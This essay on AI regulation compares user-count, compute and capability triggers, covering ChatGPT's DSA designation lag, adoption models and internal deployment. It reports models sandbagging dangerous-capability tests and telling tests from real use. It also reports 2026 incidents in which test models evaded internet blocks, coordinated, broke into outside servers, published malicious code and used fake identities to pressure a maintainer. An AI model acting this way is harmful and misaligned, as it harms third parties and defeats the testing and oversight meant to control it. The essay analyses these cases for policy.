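The tested version may also differ from the product. Meta earned its high place on the leaderboard with an unreleased, experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. A developer could test an early version and then improve the model, or call a much stronger model an update of one that has already passed. Developers constantly update models for ordinary reasons, so whether they change a model's name is weak evidence of intent to evade the threshold.

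Tests can also understate what a model can do. An overworked team may unintentionally run a weak test, with too small a budget or with the model's refusals left on. A company could also make its model underperform deliberately. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that instructions could make leading models of the time do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. A regulator comparing the two scores would have seen what looked like an ordinary, capable model that lacked dangerous knowledge. The experiment shows only that this can be done, and no regulator has yet caught a company doing it. Sometimes the model itself is the cause, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

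Training compute is harder to misstate, because it leaves traces in chip orders, electricity bills and cloud contracts. But a developer can plan a training run that stays below the threshold, or shift work to methods that the rule does not count, such as distillation. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations. Avoidance and better training methods could both explain this, but better methods are the likelier explanation, because the company published the fact itself and using less compute does not exempt it from the California law.

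Commercial pressure limits how far firms go to stay below a threshold. A company that hides its model's abilities from a regulator usually wants to advertise them to customers, who will soon discover what the model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced that their models reached, or might have reached, serious thresholds. Platforms have a similar incentive to report large audiences, since advertisers and investors like them. This pressure disappears when a company uses a model only internally, because the model has no customers and outsiders can't test it.

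### Remedies

The table compares five ways to make a trigger harder to game.

| Remedy | For user counts | For capability and compute | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Check the counting method against the logs | Check which tests ran, on which version and with what budget | The firm usually chooses the auditor |
| Outside measurement | Estimate users from web and app traffic | Rerun the tests independently | Traffic data blur features together, and testers need access |
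| Averaging periods | Use a six-month average | Little use, so take the highest score instead | An average understates a growing service |
| Anti-avoidance clauses | Forbid splitting a service to reduce its count | Cover models derived from, or very similar to, a covered one | The regulator has to prove purpose or similarity |
| Designation below the line | Allow it for services with unusual influence | Allow it for models with equivalent abilities | Firms cannot be sure in advance whether they are covered |

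The DSA requires audits only from services that have already been designated, which also select their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat notes. No auditor has to check the count of a service that reports 44 million users. The Commission can ask a service to explain how it counted its users, and Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (2025) that it looks closely at platforms whose numbers are growing. A cheap improvement would be to require an audit of the count alone from every service above, say, 30 million users. This would cover the services that have a reason to understate their numbers without burdening the thousands of others.

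Outside testing can check a firm's capability results, much as traffic data can expose a badly wrong audience figure. Testers need access to the model and a budget close to what a determined attacker would spend. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for independent evaluators and for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers matter more for capability than for user counts, because often only a coworker knows that a team stopped testing when the score began to rise.

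Averaging suits adoption because user numbers fluctuate. Under the DSA's six-month average and one-year exit rule, one quiet month does not help a firm avoid regulation. Tests for dangerous abilities should not be averaged, because a model that fails nine attempts and succeeds on the tenth can do the task. A rule should use the best result from all the runs and require the developer to report every run.

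The EU's Digital Markets Act governs how the largest platforms treat competitors and business users. Its Article 13 directly forbids companies to divide up a service in order to get below the act's thresholds, one of which is also 45 million monthly users. The words "in order to" weaken the clause because they require proof of intent, which claimants in England struggled to provide when they accused carmakers of cheating emissions tests. A clause based only on the result, like the American ban on a whole family of fentanyl-related molecules, is easier to enforce but covers some innocent cases.

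Regulators would rarely have to prove intent if they could designate a product below the threshold. The Commission used such a power under the Digital Markets Act in April 2024 to designate Apple's iPad operating system, which had not met all the numerical thresholds but had eleven times the required number of business users. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over models below its compute threshold. The DSA does not, so the Commission cannot designate Telegram without showing that it has 45 million users, however influential its channels may be. Such a power creates uncertainty for firms and would be hard to justify if designation led to prison sentences or a ban. It is easier to accept when designation leads to a risk assessment and an audit.

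### Which trigger is harder to game

An adoption trigger is harder to game than a capability test that the firm runs itself. A platform can lower its user count by a few per cent through choices that look honest, and by much more if it mixes regulated and unregulated features, as Zalando and Telegram do. But it cannot hide a large audience, and the Commission designated Pornhub even though the company's own count was below the threshold. A developer can greatly lower a test score just by running the test badly. Once outsiders can rerun the tests, adoption triggers mostly lose this advantage, and a released model may be easier to check than a user count.

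The evidence for this ranking is uneven. The disputes over user counts are real and involve money, though none has ended in a finding that a provider deliberately understated its audience. The evidence on capability tests comes from laboratory demonstrations and from leaderboard episodes in which companies wanted high scores. Few laws yet impose expensive duties based on test results, so developers have had little reason to aim for low scores. French employers did have a reason to stay below a threshold, and enough of them stopped at 49 employees for the effect to be visible in national statistics.

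## How late each trigger acts

A trigger that firms cannot game may still act too late. OpenAI openly reports that ChatGPT's search function has far more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, yet the DSA's heavier duties will apply to it only from January 2027, about 20 months after it passed the threshold. A lag like this can have four parts:

- Measurement lasts until regulators learn that the quantity has passed the threshold.
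- Legal classification lasts until they decide whether the rule covers this kind of product.
- Designation lasts until they consult whoever they must and adopt a decision.
- Compliance is the time the firm then has to prepare.

### Twenty months for ChatGPT search

OpenAI publishes a six-month average of its EU search users twice a year. Goodwin reported averages of 11.2 and 41.3 million in *ChatGPT search has 41 million average monthly users in EU*, and Kroet reported 120.4 million in *ChatGPT could face strictest set of EU rules*. The latest two averages come from the European Commission and OpenAI.

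| Six months ending | Average monthly users | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

The average number of users was 3.7 million short of the 45 million threshold at the end of March 2025. If it then rose evenly to 120.4 million over six months, it gained about 13 million a month and crossed the threshold around 8 April. If it grew by a constant percentage, it crossed in mid-April. OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 21 October 2025, and the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply.

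The cost of the lag depends on how many people used the service in the meantime. One person using it in one month is a user-month. Assuming no growth in the last three months of 2026, the total from April 2025 to December 2026 is:

(6 × 120.4 million) + (6 × 159.1 million) + (9 × 185.6 million) ≈ 3.3 billion user-months

| Part of the lag | Months | User-months |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 6 | 0.8 billion |
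| Legal classification (estimate) | 8 | 1.4 billion |
| Designation (estimate) | 2 | 0.4 billion |
| Compliance | 4 | 0.7 billion |
| Total | 20 | 3.3 billion |

User-months measure exposure, not harm. Someone who looked up a train time once in May counts as much as someone who asked about an election every day that month. ChatGPT search had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines throughout, so the lag delayed only the heavier duties.

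Enforcement takes even longer. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risk of illegal products, according to Rijo. If OpenAI broke its new duties and its case moved at the same pace, a fine would come around August 2028, more than three years after the service passed the threshold.

### Delay from counting and delay from classification

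Counting users caused about six months of the delay, partly through bad luck. ChatGPT search passed the threshold within about two weeks after a reporting period ended, so the crossing went unreported for almost as long as the rules allow. If it had happened two weeks earlier, OpenAI would probably have had to publish it in April. Monthly reports, which Röttger and colleagues propose for AI models, would have cut those six months to a few weeks.

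Using a six-month average adds further delay. While ChatGPT search was growing by about a fifth each month, its latest monthly use was roughly 1.6 times the average. Monthly use therefore probably passed 45 million in February 2025, two months before the average did. Counted from then, the lag is closer to 22 months.

The rest of the delay before designation came after the user figure was public. When nobody doubted that the rule applied, the Commission has taken about two months to designate a service. The first platforms had to publish their figures by 17 February 2023, and the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023) announced 19 designations on 25 April. Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024 and was designated that April. Temu, according to Inside Retail Asia, averaged about 75 million users in the six months to March 2024, and the Commission designated it on 31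 May. ChatGPT took ten months, so uncertainty about what kind of service it was seems to have added about eight.

ChatGPT was hard to classify as a search engine under the DSA because a search engine must be an intermediary service, which handles other people's content, and a chatbot writes its own answers. In October 2025 a Commission spokesperson said that officials had begun an assessment, and designation was still hypothetical according to Stieffatre's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. In February 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued that the user count was "unambiguous" and that the legal definition was broad enough to cover ChatGPT because it does not require a list of links. The Commission was still deciding in April, when OpenAI reported 159 million users, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions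 over classification under EU digital law* (2026).

The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as a platform. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platform law generally shields companies from liability for what their users post. Treating a chatbot as a platform would have implied that its answers are someone else's content, which might have given OpenAI the same protection. The Commission instead called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. This legal problem has consequences for other companies too.

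Solving it may not have had to take until August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that their paper three years earlier had set out ways to designate ChatGPT. They also write that both OpenAI and the Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. US threats of trade measures over the EU's digital rules may also have contributed to the delay. The public record does not show how much of the delay came from the threats and how much from the problem itself.

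WhatsApp's case suggests that mixed services are slow to classify even when AI isn't involved. Its Channels feature averaged 46.8 million users in the second half of 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *Social Links*, but the Commission did not designate it until January 2026, nearly 13 months after that period ended. The Commission called WhatsApp a hybrid service too, because it combines private messaging with public broadcasts.

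Regulators can shorten this part of the lag without changing the threshold if they classify a product while it is still growing, say when it reaches 10 million users. ChatGPT search had already averaged 11.2 million by October 2024, so even a ten-month assessment could have finished before OpenAI reported crossing the threshold. The Commission should also be able to classify the next chatbot with a search function faster, since it has now decided one such case. The lag would then be about nine months, with an average wait of three months for the user figures, two months for designation and four for compliance.

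### Why the same lag costs more when growth is faster

New products often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth looks exponential at first, is fastest when half of the eventual users have joined, and then slows. The logistic curve is the simplest version:

users at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the eventual number of users, r sets how fast the product spreads, and m is the time at which it has K/2 users. The ratio of current users to eventual users who have yet to join grows by the same factor every month.

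Suppose a service will eventually have 225 million users, half the EU's population. When it passes 45 million, it has one user for every four people yet to join, a ratio of 0.25. If the ratio doubles every five months, it doubles four times during a 20-month lag and reaches 4. At that point the service has 180 million users. The table shows the same calculation for slower growth and for a threshold of 9 million, about 2% of the population.

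| Time for the ratio to double | Users when duties apply, 9 million threshold | User-months during the lag | Users when duties apply, 45 million threshold | User-months during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 17 million | 0.3 billion | 75 million | 1.2 billion |
| 10 months | 32 million | 0.4 billion | 113 million | 1.5 billion |
| 5 months | 90 million | 0.8 billion | 180 million | 2.3 billion |

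The lag is 20 months in every row, but the fastest-growing service has more than twice as many users as the slowest when the duties begin. ChatGPT search, with 185.6 million users by September 2026, resembles the bottom row. It accumulated 3.3 billion user-months, more than the table's 2.3 billion, because it grew faster than the curve in mid-2025 and more slowly afterwards.

Lowering the threshold reduces exposure, but it gains the least time when products grow fastest. A service takes about 52 months to grow from 9 to 45 million users in the top row and only 13 months in the bottom row. With a 20-month lag, the threshold would have to be about 3.5 million users for the duties to apply to the fastest service by the time it reaches 45 million. Shortening the lag therefore helps more than lowering the threshold when products spread quickly.

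Older technologies gave regulators much more time to act. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone about six, and that newer technologies have generally spread faster. At the telephone's average pace, another 2% of households would have adopted it during a 20-month lag. ChatGPT search added about 140 million users, 31% of the EU's population, in the 17 months after it passed the threshold. Households were as slow to buy digital televisions as they had been to adopt older technologies, so Congress's trouble with its 85% test came from waiting for people to adopt, not from reacting late afterward.

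### How early a capability trigger can act

Developers learn a model's training compute first, then its test results, and finally its user numbers. The timeline below shows when they would learn each for a hypothetical model that takes three months to train and reaches an average of 45 million EU users ten months after release.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer plans the training run, so a compute trigger can act |
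| 3 | Training ends |
| 4 | Testers finish their work, so a capability test can act |
| 5 | The developer releases the model |
| 8 to 17 | Open-weight models reach the same level |
| 15 | The six-month average passes 45 million |
| 24 | User-based duties apply, if classification is clear |
| 35 | User-based duties apply, with ChatGPT's lag |

The estimate for open-weight models rests on two figures from Epoch AI, which put their delay behind the best closed models at about a year in 2024 and about three months in 2025. The figures are based on different measures, so they are weak evidence that the gap is closing. Both also reflect general ability, and a specific ability such as hacking could spread sooner or later than the average. But with either delay, anyone with enough computing power would have access to the hypothetical model's abilities well before the user-based duties applied to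 that model.

Under these assumptions, test results give 4 to 13 months' warning before comparable open-weight models arrive. A regulator that takes two months to designate a model and gives its developer four months to comply would be in time with a 13-month warning but two months late with a 4-month one. If it also spent eight months settling what the law covers, as it did for ChatGPT, it would be late even with a 13-month warning.

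In this case, the duties would make the new ability known early, so that software companies can fix flaws and hospitals can strengthen their networks before attackers have the same tool. They would not stop other developers from publishing open-weight models.

Capability triggers can also act late, because testers may miss an ability that users later discover, and hacking tests have become outdated faster than legislatures pass most laws. A compute trigger avoids both delays, but partly by covering models that turn out to be harmless.

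### The cost of acting early

Verfassungsblog cites estimates that the DSA's heaviest tier costs a large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. At the higher figure, 20 months of compliance would have cost OpenAI about €430 million, or €0.13 per user per month over 3.3 billion user-months. The lag was therefore a net loss for society only if the duties would have prevented more than €0.13 of harm per user per month.

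By the same calculation, a small service with a steady 5 million users would have 100 million user-months in 20 months, so the duties would have to prevent about €4.30 of harm per user per month to justify the same spending. A smaller firm would probably spend less because it has fewer systems to audit, but part of the cost would be the same at any size.

Duties that start early can also favor firms that are already large. Profits fell by 12.1% at small IT firms and by 4.6% at large ones after the EU's data protection law took effect, according to a study that Verfassungsblog cites. That law applied to firms of every size, so it is an imperfect guide to rules with a threshold. It is a better guide to what would happen if regulators cut the threshold to 3.5 million users to make up for a long lag.

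The burden of acting early depends on what the rule requires as well as what triggers it. Having to report a planned training run is a small burden on a developer, even if most of its models are harmless. But forbidding the run until the developer proves the model safe could delay useful medicines or software along with any dangers.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. A compute trigger acts while AI is still easy to change but its harms are poorly understood, whereas a threshold of 45 million users acts when there is plenty of evidence but much more to undo.

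ChatGPT search became harder to change while the Commission was assessing it. OpenAI built search fully into the product, users can make it their browser's default search engine, and advertising in ChatGPT reached Europe weeks before the designation, as Vermeulen and Lemoine report. OpenAI must now set up a public register of advertisements for an advertising business that is already running.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and reverse easily. Offering a hosted chatbot meets this standard fairly well because its developer can update it quickly, although schools and companies that have reorganised their work around it cannot change back as fast. Publishing a powerful model's parameters meets it poorly because nobody can recall the copies. This is a reason to set earlier triggers for publishing parameters than for offering a chatbot.

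According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, other scholars have described the same tension with more stress on uncertainty than on the order of events. This raises the question of how people learn about the harm, which Collingridge's version leaves open. Some economists assume that people learn about it over time, and others that they learn only through use of the technology. Whether waiting is wise depends largely on this assumption.

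### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would damage every sector using it in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors could not switch back. They assume that people learn about the risk as time passes, growing more confident with each year without a disaster that none is coming.

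In a simple version of the model, a planner who cares about the whole of society should let a sector switch when:

N − O > p × λ × η × [O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the sector's gain from using the new technology now. On the right, p is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. Their product is the yearly risk of getting stuck. The bracket is the total loss from then on, which is the old technology's output plus damage of δ times the new technology's output, minus the output the sector still gets. Losses grow at the rates g_O and g_N and are discounted at the rate ρ, which is how much less people value the future each year.

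In the paper's main example, the probability p that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. Such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05), and half the sectors would then be stuck with the new technology (η = 0.5). A sector's yearly risk of being stuck when disaster strikes is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5%. Damage ranges from one to five times output, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the expected loss in the most dangerous sector is at first more than 1.4 times its output, so that sector should wait to adopt it. After 20 years without a disaster, p falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

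Sectors should switch to the new technology gradually, the safest first, with full adoption taking about 40 years. If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress lengthens the wait because the damage grows with capability and because a short delay matters less when the future is richer.

The length of the wait depends on numbers nobody knows, including the growth and discount rates. With a 4% discount rate, raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% narrows the gap between the two rates from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, so future damage counts seven times as heavily. With a 5% discount rate, it would count only twice as heavily. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster progress should speed up adoption in sectors where the damage is small compared with the benefits, though they urge caution about their conclusions.

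Companies in the model adopt the new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this, but governments may not know enough to set them. A simpler policy lets low-risk sectors choose freely and bars high-risk ones from the technology until a set date. Restrictions in the model start strict where the possible harm is greatest and loosen as evidence of safety builds up, whereas the DSA's duties are light for small services and grow heavier as use spreads.

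### Learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans questions the assumption that knowledge arrives with time. In his two-period model, regulators learn of a harm only if people use the technology, and wider use makes them more likely to notice it. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and also damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. With a 25% chance that it is harmful, the expected damage equals the benefit, so a planner who learns nothing is indifferent between adopting and waiting.

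The chance to learn from adoption gives the planner a reason to prefer one level of adoption over another. If people can later stop using the technology, the planner should let everyone adopt it immediately, because that reveals for certain whether it is harmful before the second period. If they cannot stop, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, the planner should let half of them adopt it. That gives a 50% chance of noticing any harm while limiting how many people are stuck with the technology.

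The two models suit different risks. Testers can discover whether an AI system hacks into networks by running it in a laboratory, so they can learn about this risk through time and effort without any customers, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Laboratory tests are much worse at revealing whether millions of people will become emotionally dependent on a chatbot or slowly absorb its political bias. People have to use the chatbot before such harms can be studied well, so a user threshold is a reasonable time to start looking closely.

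Gans's argument works only if someone is monitoring for harm. In his model, wider use makes a signal of harm more likely, but millions of people took Vioxx for years while most doctors saw nothing unusual. If only the heavier duties require a company to study its product's effects and share data with researchers, a long lag before they apply delays the learning that was supposed to justify early adoption.

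### How fast AI really spreads

How late each trigger acts depends on how quickly AI spreads, which researchers dispute. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They treat the invention of new methods, the building of products, early use by individuals, and the slow adaptation of organisations as separate stages. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a hospital may need years to change its procedures, training and insurance.

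Their evidence is a gap between how many people use AI and how much they use it. Narayanan's slides report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the hours share, which assumes that people get about 25% more done while using AI.

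More recent figures show widespread use growing quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts adoption of generative AI, for work or personal use, at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users said they used it weekly, but only a quarter used it daily. This implies that about 55% of people use it weekly and 16% daily. Surveys of use at work disagree, with some finding nearly 50% and another reporting a fall. Firms in many countries have adopted AI, led by those in the United States, but a firm can count as an adopter after buying a few licences.

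Even if the average user had not increased their hours, the rise from 40% to 62% would bring the share of working hours to between 0.8% and 5.4%. The upper figure would be a large change over two or three years, and the lower one would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Hours also become a poorer measure as people hand work to software agents. An engineer who spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all night adds only ten minutes to the total.

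Both descriptions can be true, because the number of accounts and the depth of use are different measures. The DSA's user threshold tracks accounts, since it counts even a person who searches once a month. If a quarter of ChatGPT search's monthly users in the EU used it daily, it would have had about 46 million daily users in September 2026. A threshold of 45 million daily users would then have caught it roughly 17 months later than the present rule did.

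Slow adaptation gives regulators more time to address harms that need deep use, such as whole occupations disappearing or schools becoming unable to teach without a chatbot. It gives them little extra time for harms that can come from brief use, such as wrong information about polling dates, which can reach a person who asks one question a month. How soon cyberattacks become a threat depends on how quickly a capable model reaches the few people who want to misuse it, and neither the number of accounts nor the working hours spent using AI measure that.

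## Which AI systems each trigger misses

An AI model can also attack outsiders before anyone but its developer has used it. An adoption trigger would not apply to such a model, however low its threshold. Capability triggers miss ordinary models that do a little harm to each of a very large number of people. A better threshold would close some of these gaps, but others exist because the trigger measures the wrong quantity.

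### Break-ins by models under test

In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Copies of the research model that were stuck on their tasks got around the controls blocking their internet access, left messages for one another and looked for answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own tests until 20 July.

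The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. A later search found a fourth incident, from January. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed in about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions.

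AISI saw similar behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at a hacking challenge, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5. That model had few customers because Anthropic offered it only by invitation, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes.

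Lowering the user threshold would not have helped, because OpenAI's research model had no customers and a threshold of one user would cover every student project. User counts also leave out third parties that a model harms, such as Hugging Face, which never used OpenAI's model.

A capability trigger fits these cases better. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of the Claude models, also internal, was roughly as capable as Mythos 5. But the trigger helps only if its duties apply before release, which is disputed in the EU. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal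 research. Legal experts have doubted this because the incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research.

### Internal use under four legal frameworks

After testing a model, a company may use it internally and never sell it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine how four legal frameworks treat such use. They note that internal systems often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. For example, an internal research system might be able to change its developer's code or start a training run, which a public chatbot cannot do.

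| Framework | Does internal use bring duties? | What regulators learn about internal models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, once a company puts a system to its own use | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential risk summaries each quarter, and incident reports within 15 days |
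| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers with a link to New York | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours and a register of developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill | In part, but the ban on non-compliant systems applies only to release outside the company | Code, training data and model parameters, if officials ask for them |

The two state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A model that 200 engineers consult occasionally might count, while one that runs experiments alone every night might not.

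The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the market, and a recital adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that a company uses in its own operations, but that regulators would not receive the detailed reports on these models, because those reports are due only when a model is placed on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if the recital makes internal use count as placing on the market, the detailed reports should arguably be due as well.

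Companies also change internal models without public releases that would prompt a new assessment. All three laws largely let the company decide when a change is big enough to matter. Suppose a company updates an internal model every week, and each update raises its success rate on a hacking test by a relative 3%. A rate of 20% would reach 29% after 13 weeks, even though no single update looked important.

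Regulators can't easily check whether a law covers a model. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need to know a model's training compute and abilities to show that the law covers it, but can't demand that information until they have shown this. New York's register helps by identifying developers, but not the models they run. California's law protects staff who report dangers, but New York's does not.

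A trigger based on internal use would also have missed OpenAI's research model in the July break-ins. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as a system doing useful work inside the company that built it, which excludes models still in testing. They suggest that duties could instead depend on what a system does and can reach, including whether it operates with reduced safeguards. The safeguards condition would have covered the tests at both companies, because each had switched off protections that its public models have.

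Capability is still the right measure for internal models, but the event that starts the duties needs to change, perhaps from the first sale to the first run with reduced safeguards. Companies would still have to report those runs themselves, and the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing they could have reported.

### Open-weight models

Röttger and colleagues propose reports of user numbers, but these would leave out people who run an open-weight model at home. This matters little for harms that depend on millions of users, such as political bias. If hosting companies report 5 million users and another 20,000 people run the model at home, the count is only 0.4% too low.

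For deliberate misuse, those 20,000 people matter most. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has a good reason to avoid a hosting company that keeps records and can close accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But its ratings apply to large commercial providers, not to people's own computers. Further training can also remove a model's built-in safeguards, leaving only the hosting platform's controls, which someone running the model at home does not use.

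A better user threshold would not close this gap, because the dangerous users are not counted. Regulators know who developed the model and when it was published, so a capability test before publication could work. Testers would have to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and trained it further, because the most dangerous users will not run the model as published.

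### Specialised scientific models

Some scientific models could be dangerous with only a few hundred users, for example if they helped to design a more harmful virus. An adoption trigger would miss these models, and a capability trigger based on training compute can miss them too. The American company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model that designs proteins, with about 1.07 × 10^24 operations, roughly a ninth of the EU's threshold. It is also unclear whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would cover a model that can't write an email or summarise a report.

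The 2023 US executive order, which is no longer in force, set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 would have exceeded it tenfold. A lower threshold for a named field can therefore catch some of the models that a general compute threshold misses.

Even within one field, the operation count is a poor indicator of danger. A model trained on human viruses could have used as much computation as one trained only on soil bacteria. A rule could combine the lower threshold with a condition on the training data, whose contents the developer knows before training starts. It would then cover the virus model but not the bacteria model.

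### Agents and what to count instead of users

User counts are an especially poor measure of how much agents do. Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents around the clock from one account. The company counts as one user, but its agents work 3.6 million hours in a 30-day month. It would take about 5 million people, each using a chatbot for ten minutes a week, to match those hours.

Regulators could count three other things.

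- **Computation used to run the model.** Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on the total that a company may use on an internal system before the duties apply. They think this would be hard to game but might not track risk closely.
- **Actions**, such as messages sent, files changed or payments made.
- **Permissions**, meaning what the agent can reach. Kwon and Casper also suggest triggers based on access to sensitive infrastructure.

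The EU's Code of Practice already comes close to using two of these. It lists access to more tools and an increase in the computation used to run a model as changes that can require an updated risk report. But the provider decides whether a change is material, and the Code sets no numerical threshold.

A limit on computation would separate heavy agent use from ordinary use. Suppose the limit is 10^22 operations and a model uses 10^12 for each word it reads or writes. The company can then process 10 billion words before the duties apply. The 5,000 agents would reach the limit in two days if each handled a million words a day. With the same model, 200 engineers who each exchanged 20,000 words a day would take almost seven years to reach it.

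Such a limit would not prevent a break-in. The Claude runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. At a million words a day, even the longest would have used about 1/7,000 of the limit. Counting computation is better suited to risks that grow with the amount of work, such as agents speeding up AI research.

It would also address a weakness in training thresholds, which do not count computation used after training. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if it makes many attempts or reasons for longer. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would be a poor remedy, because the same model could be harmless when a customer pays for only one attempt.

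Actions are closer to the harm, but counting them gives harmless and dangerous actions the same weight. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet, which a limit on outgoing connections would have caught. The agent that pressured the software maintainer in AISI's test took far fewer but more alarming actions. An agent that renamed 9,000 photographs would reach the same count as the scan without doing anything of concern.

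Permissions seem the most promising of the three, since an agent cannot empty a payment system it cannot reach. But the 2026 incidents show that an agent's actual access may differ from the access a company grants. Anthropic mistakenly believed its test environment had no internet access, and OpenAI's agents found a way around the company's block on internet access. A trigger based on permissions granted would have covered only AISI's tests, where staff had chosen to allow access. Regulators would have to require companies to test what agents can actually reach.

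### Ability and behaviour

Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, not what it tends to do unasked. The 2026 incidents depended on both. Anthropic rebuilt part of the test in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time.

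If all three models scored equally on a hacking test, a capability trigger based on that test would treat them alike at any threshold, even though Mythos 5 was more than twice as likely to attack an outsider. To separate them, a regulator would need a second test that measures how often a model exceeds its instructions when its task is hard or impossible.

Such tests are less mature than hacking tests. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious, partly because the company had never set an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether it was real. Anthropic is also cautious about its new figures because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

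### Small rates among very many users

Capability triggers also miss harm from models that are very widely used but not especially capable. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which would mean about 1.2 million people have such conversations each week.

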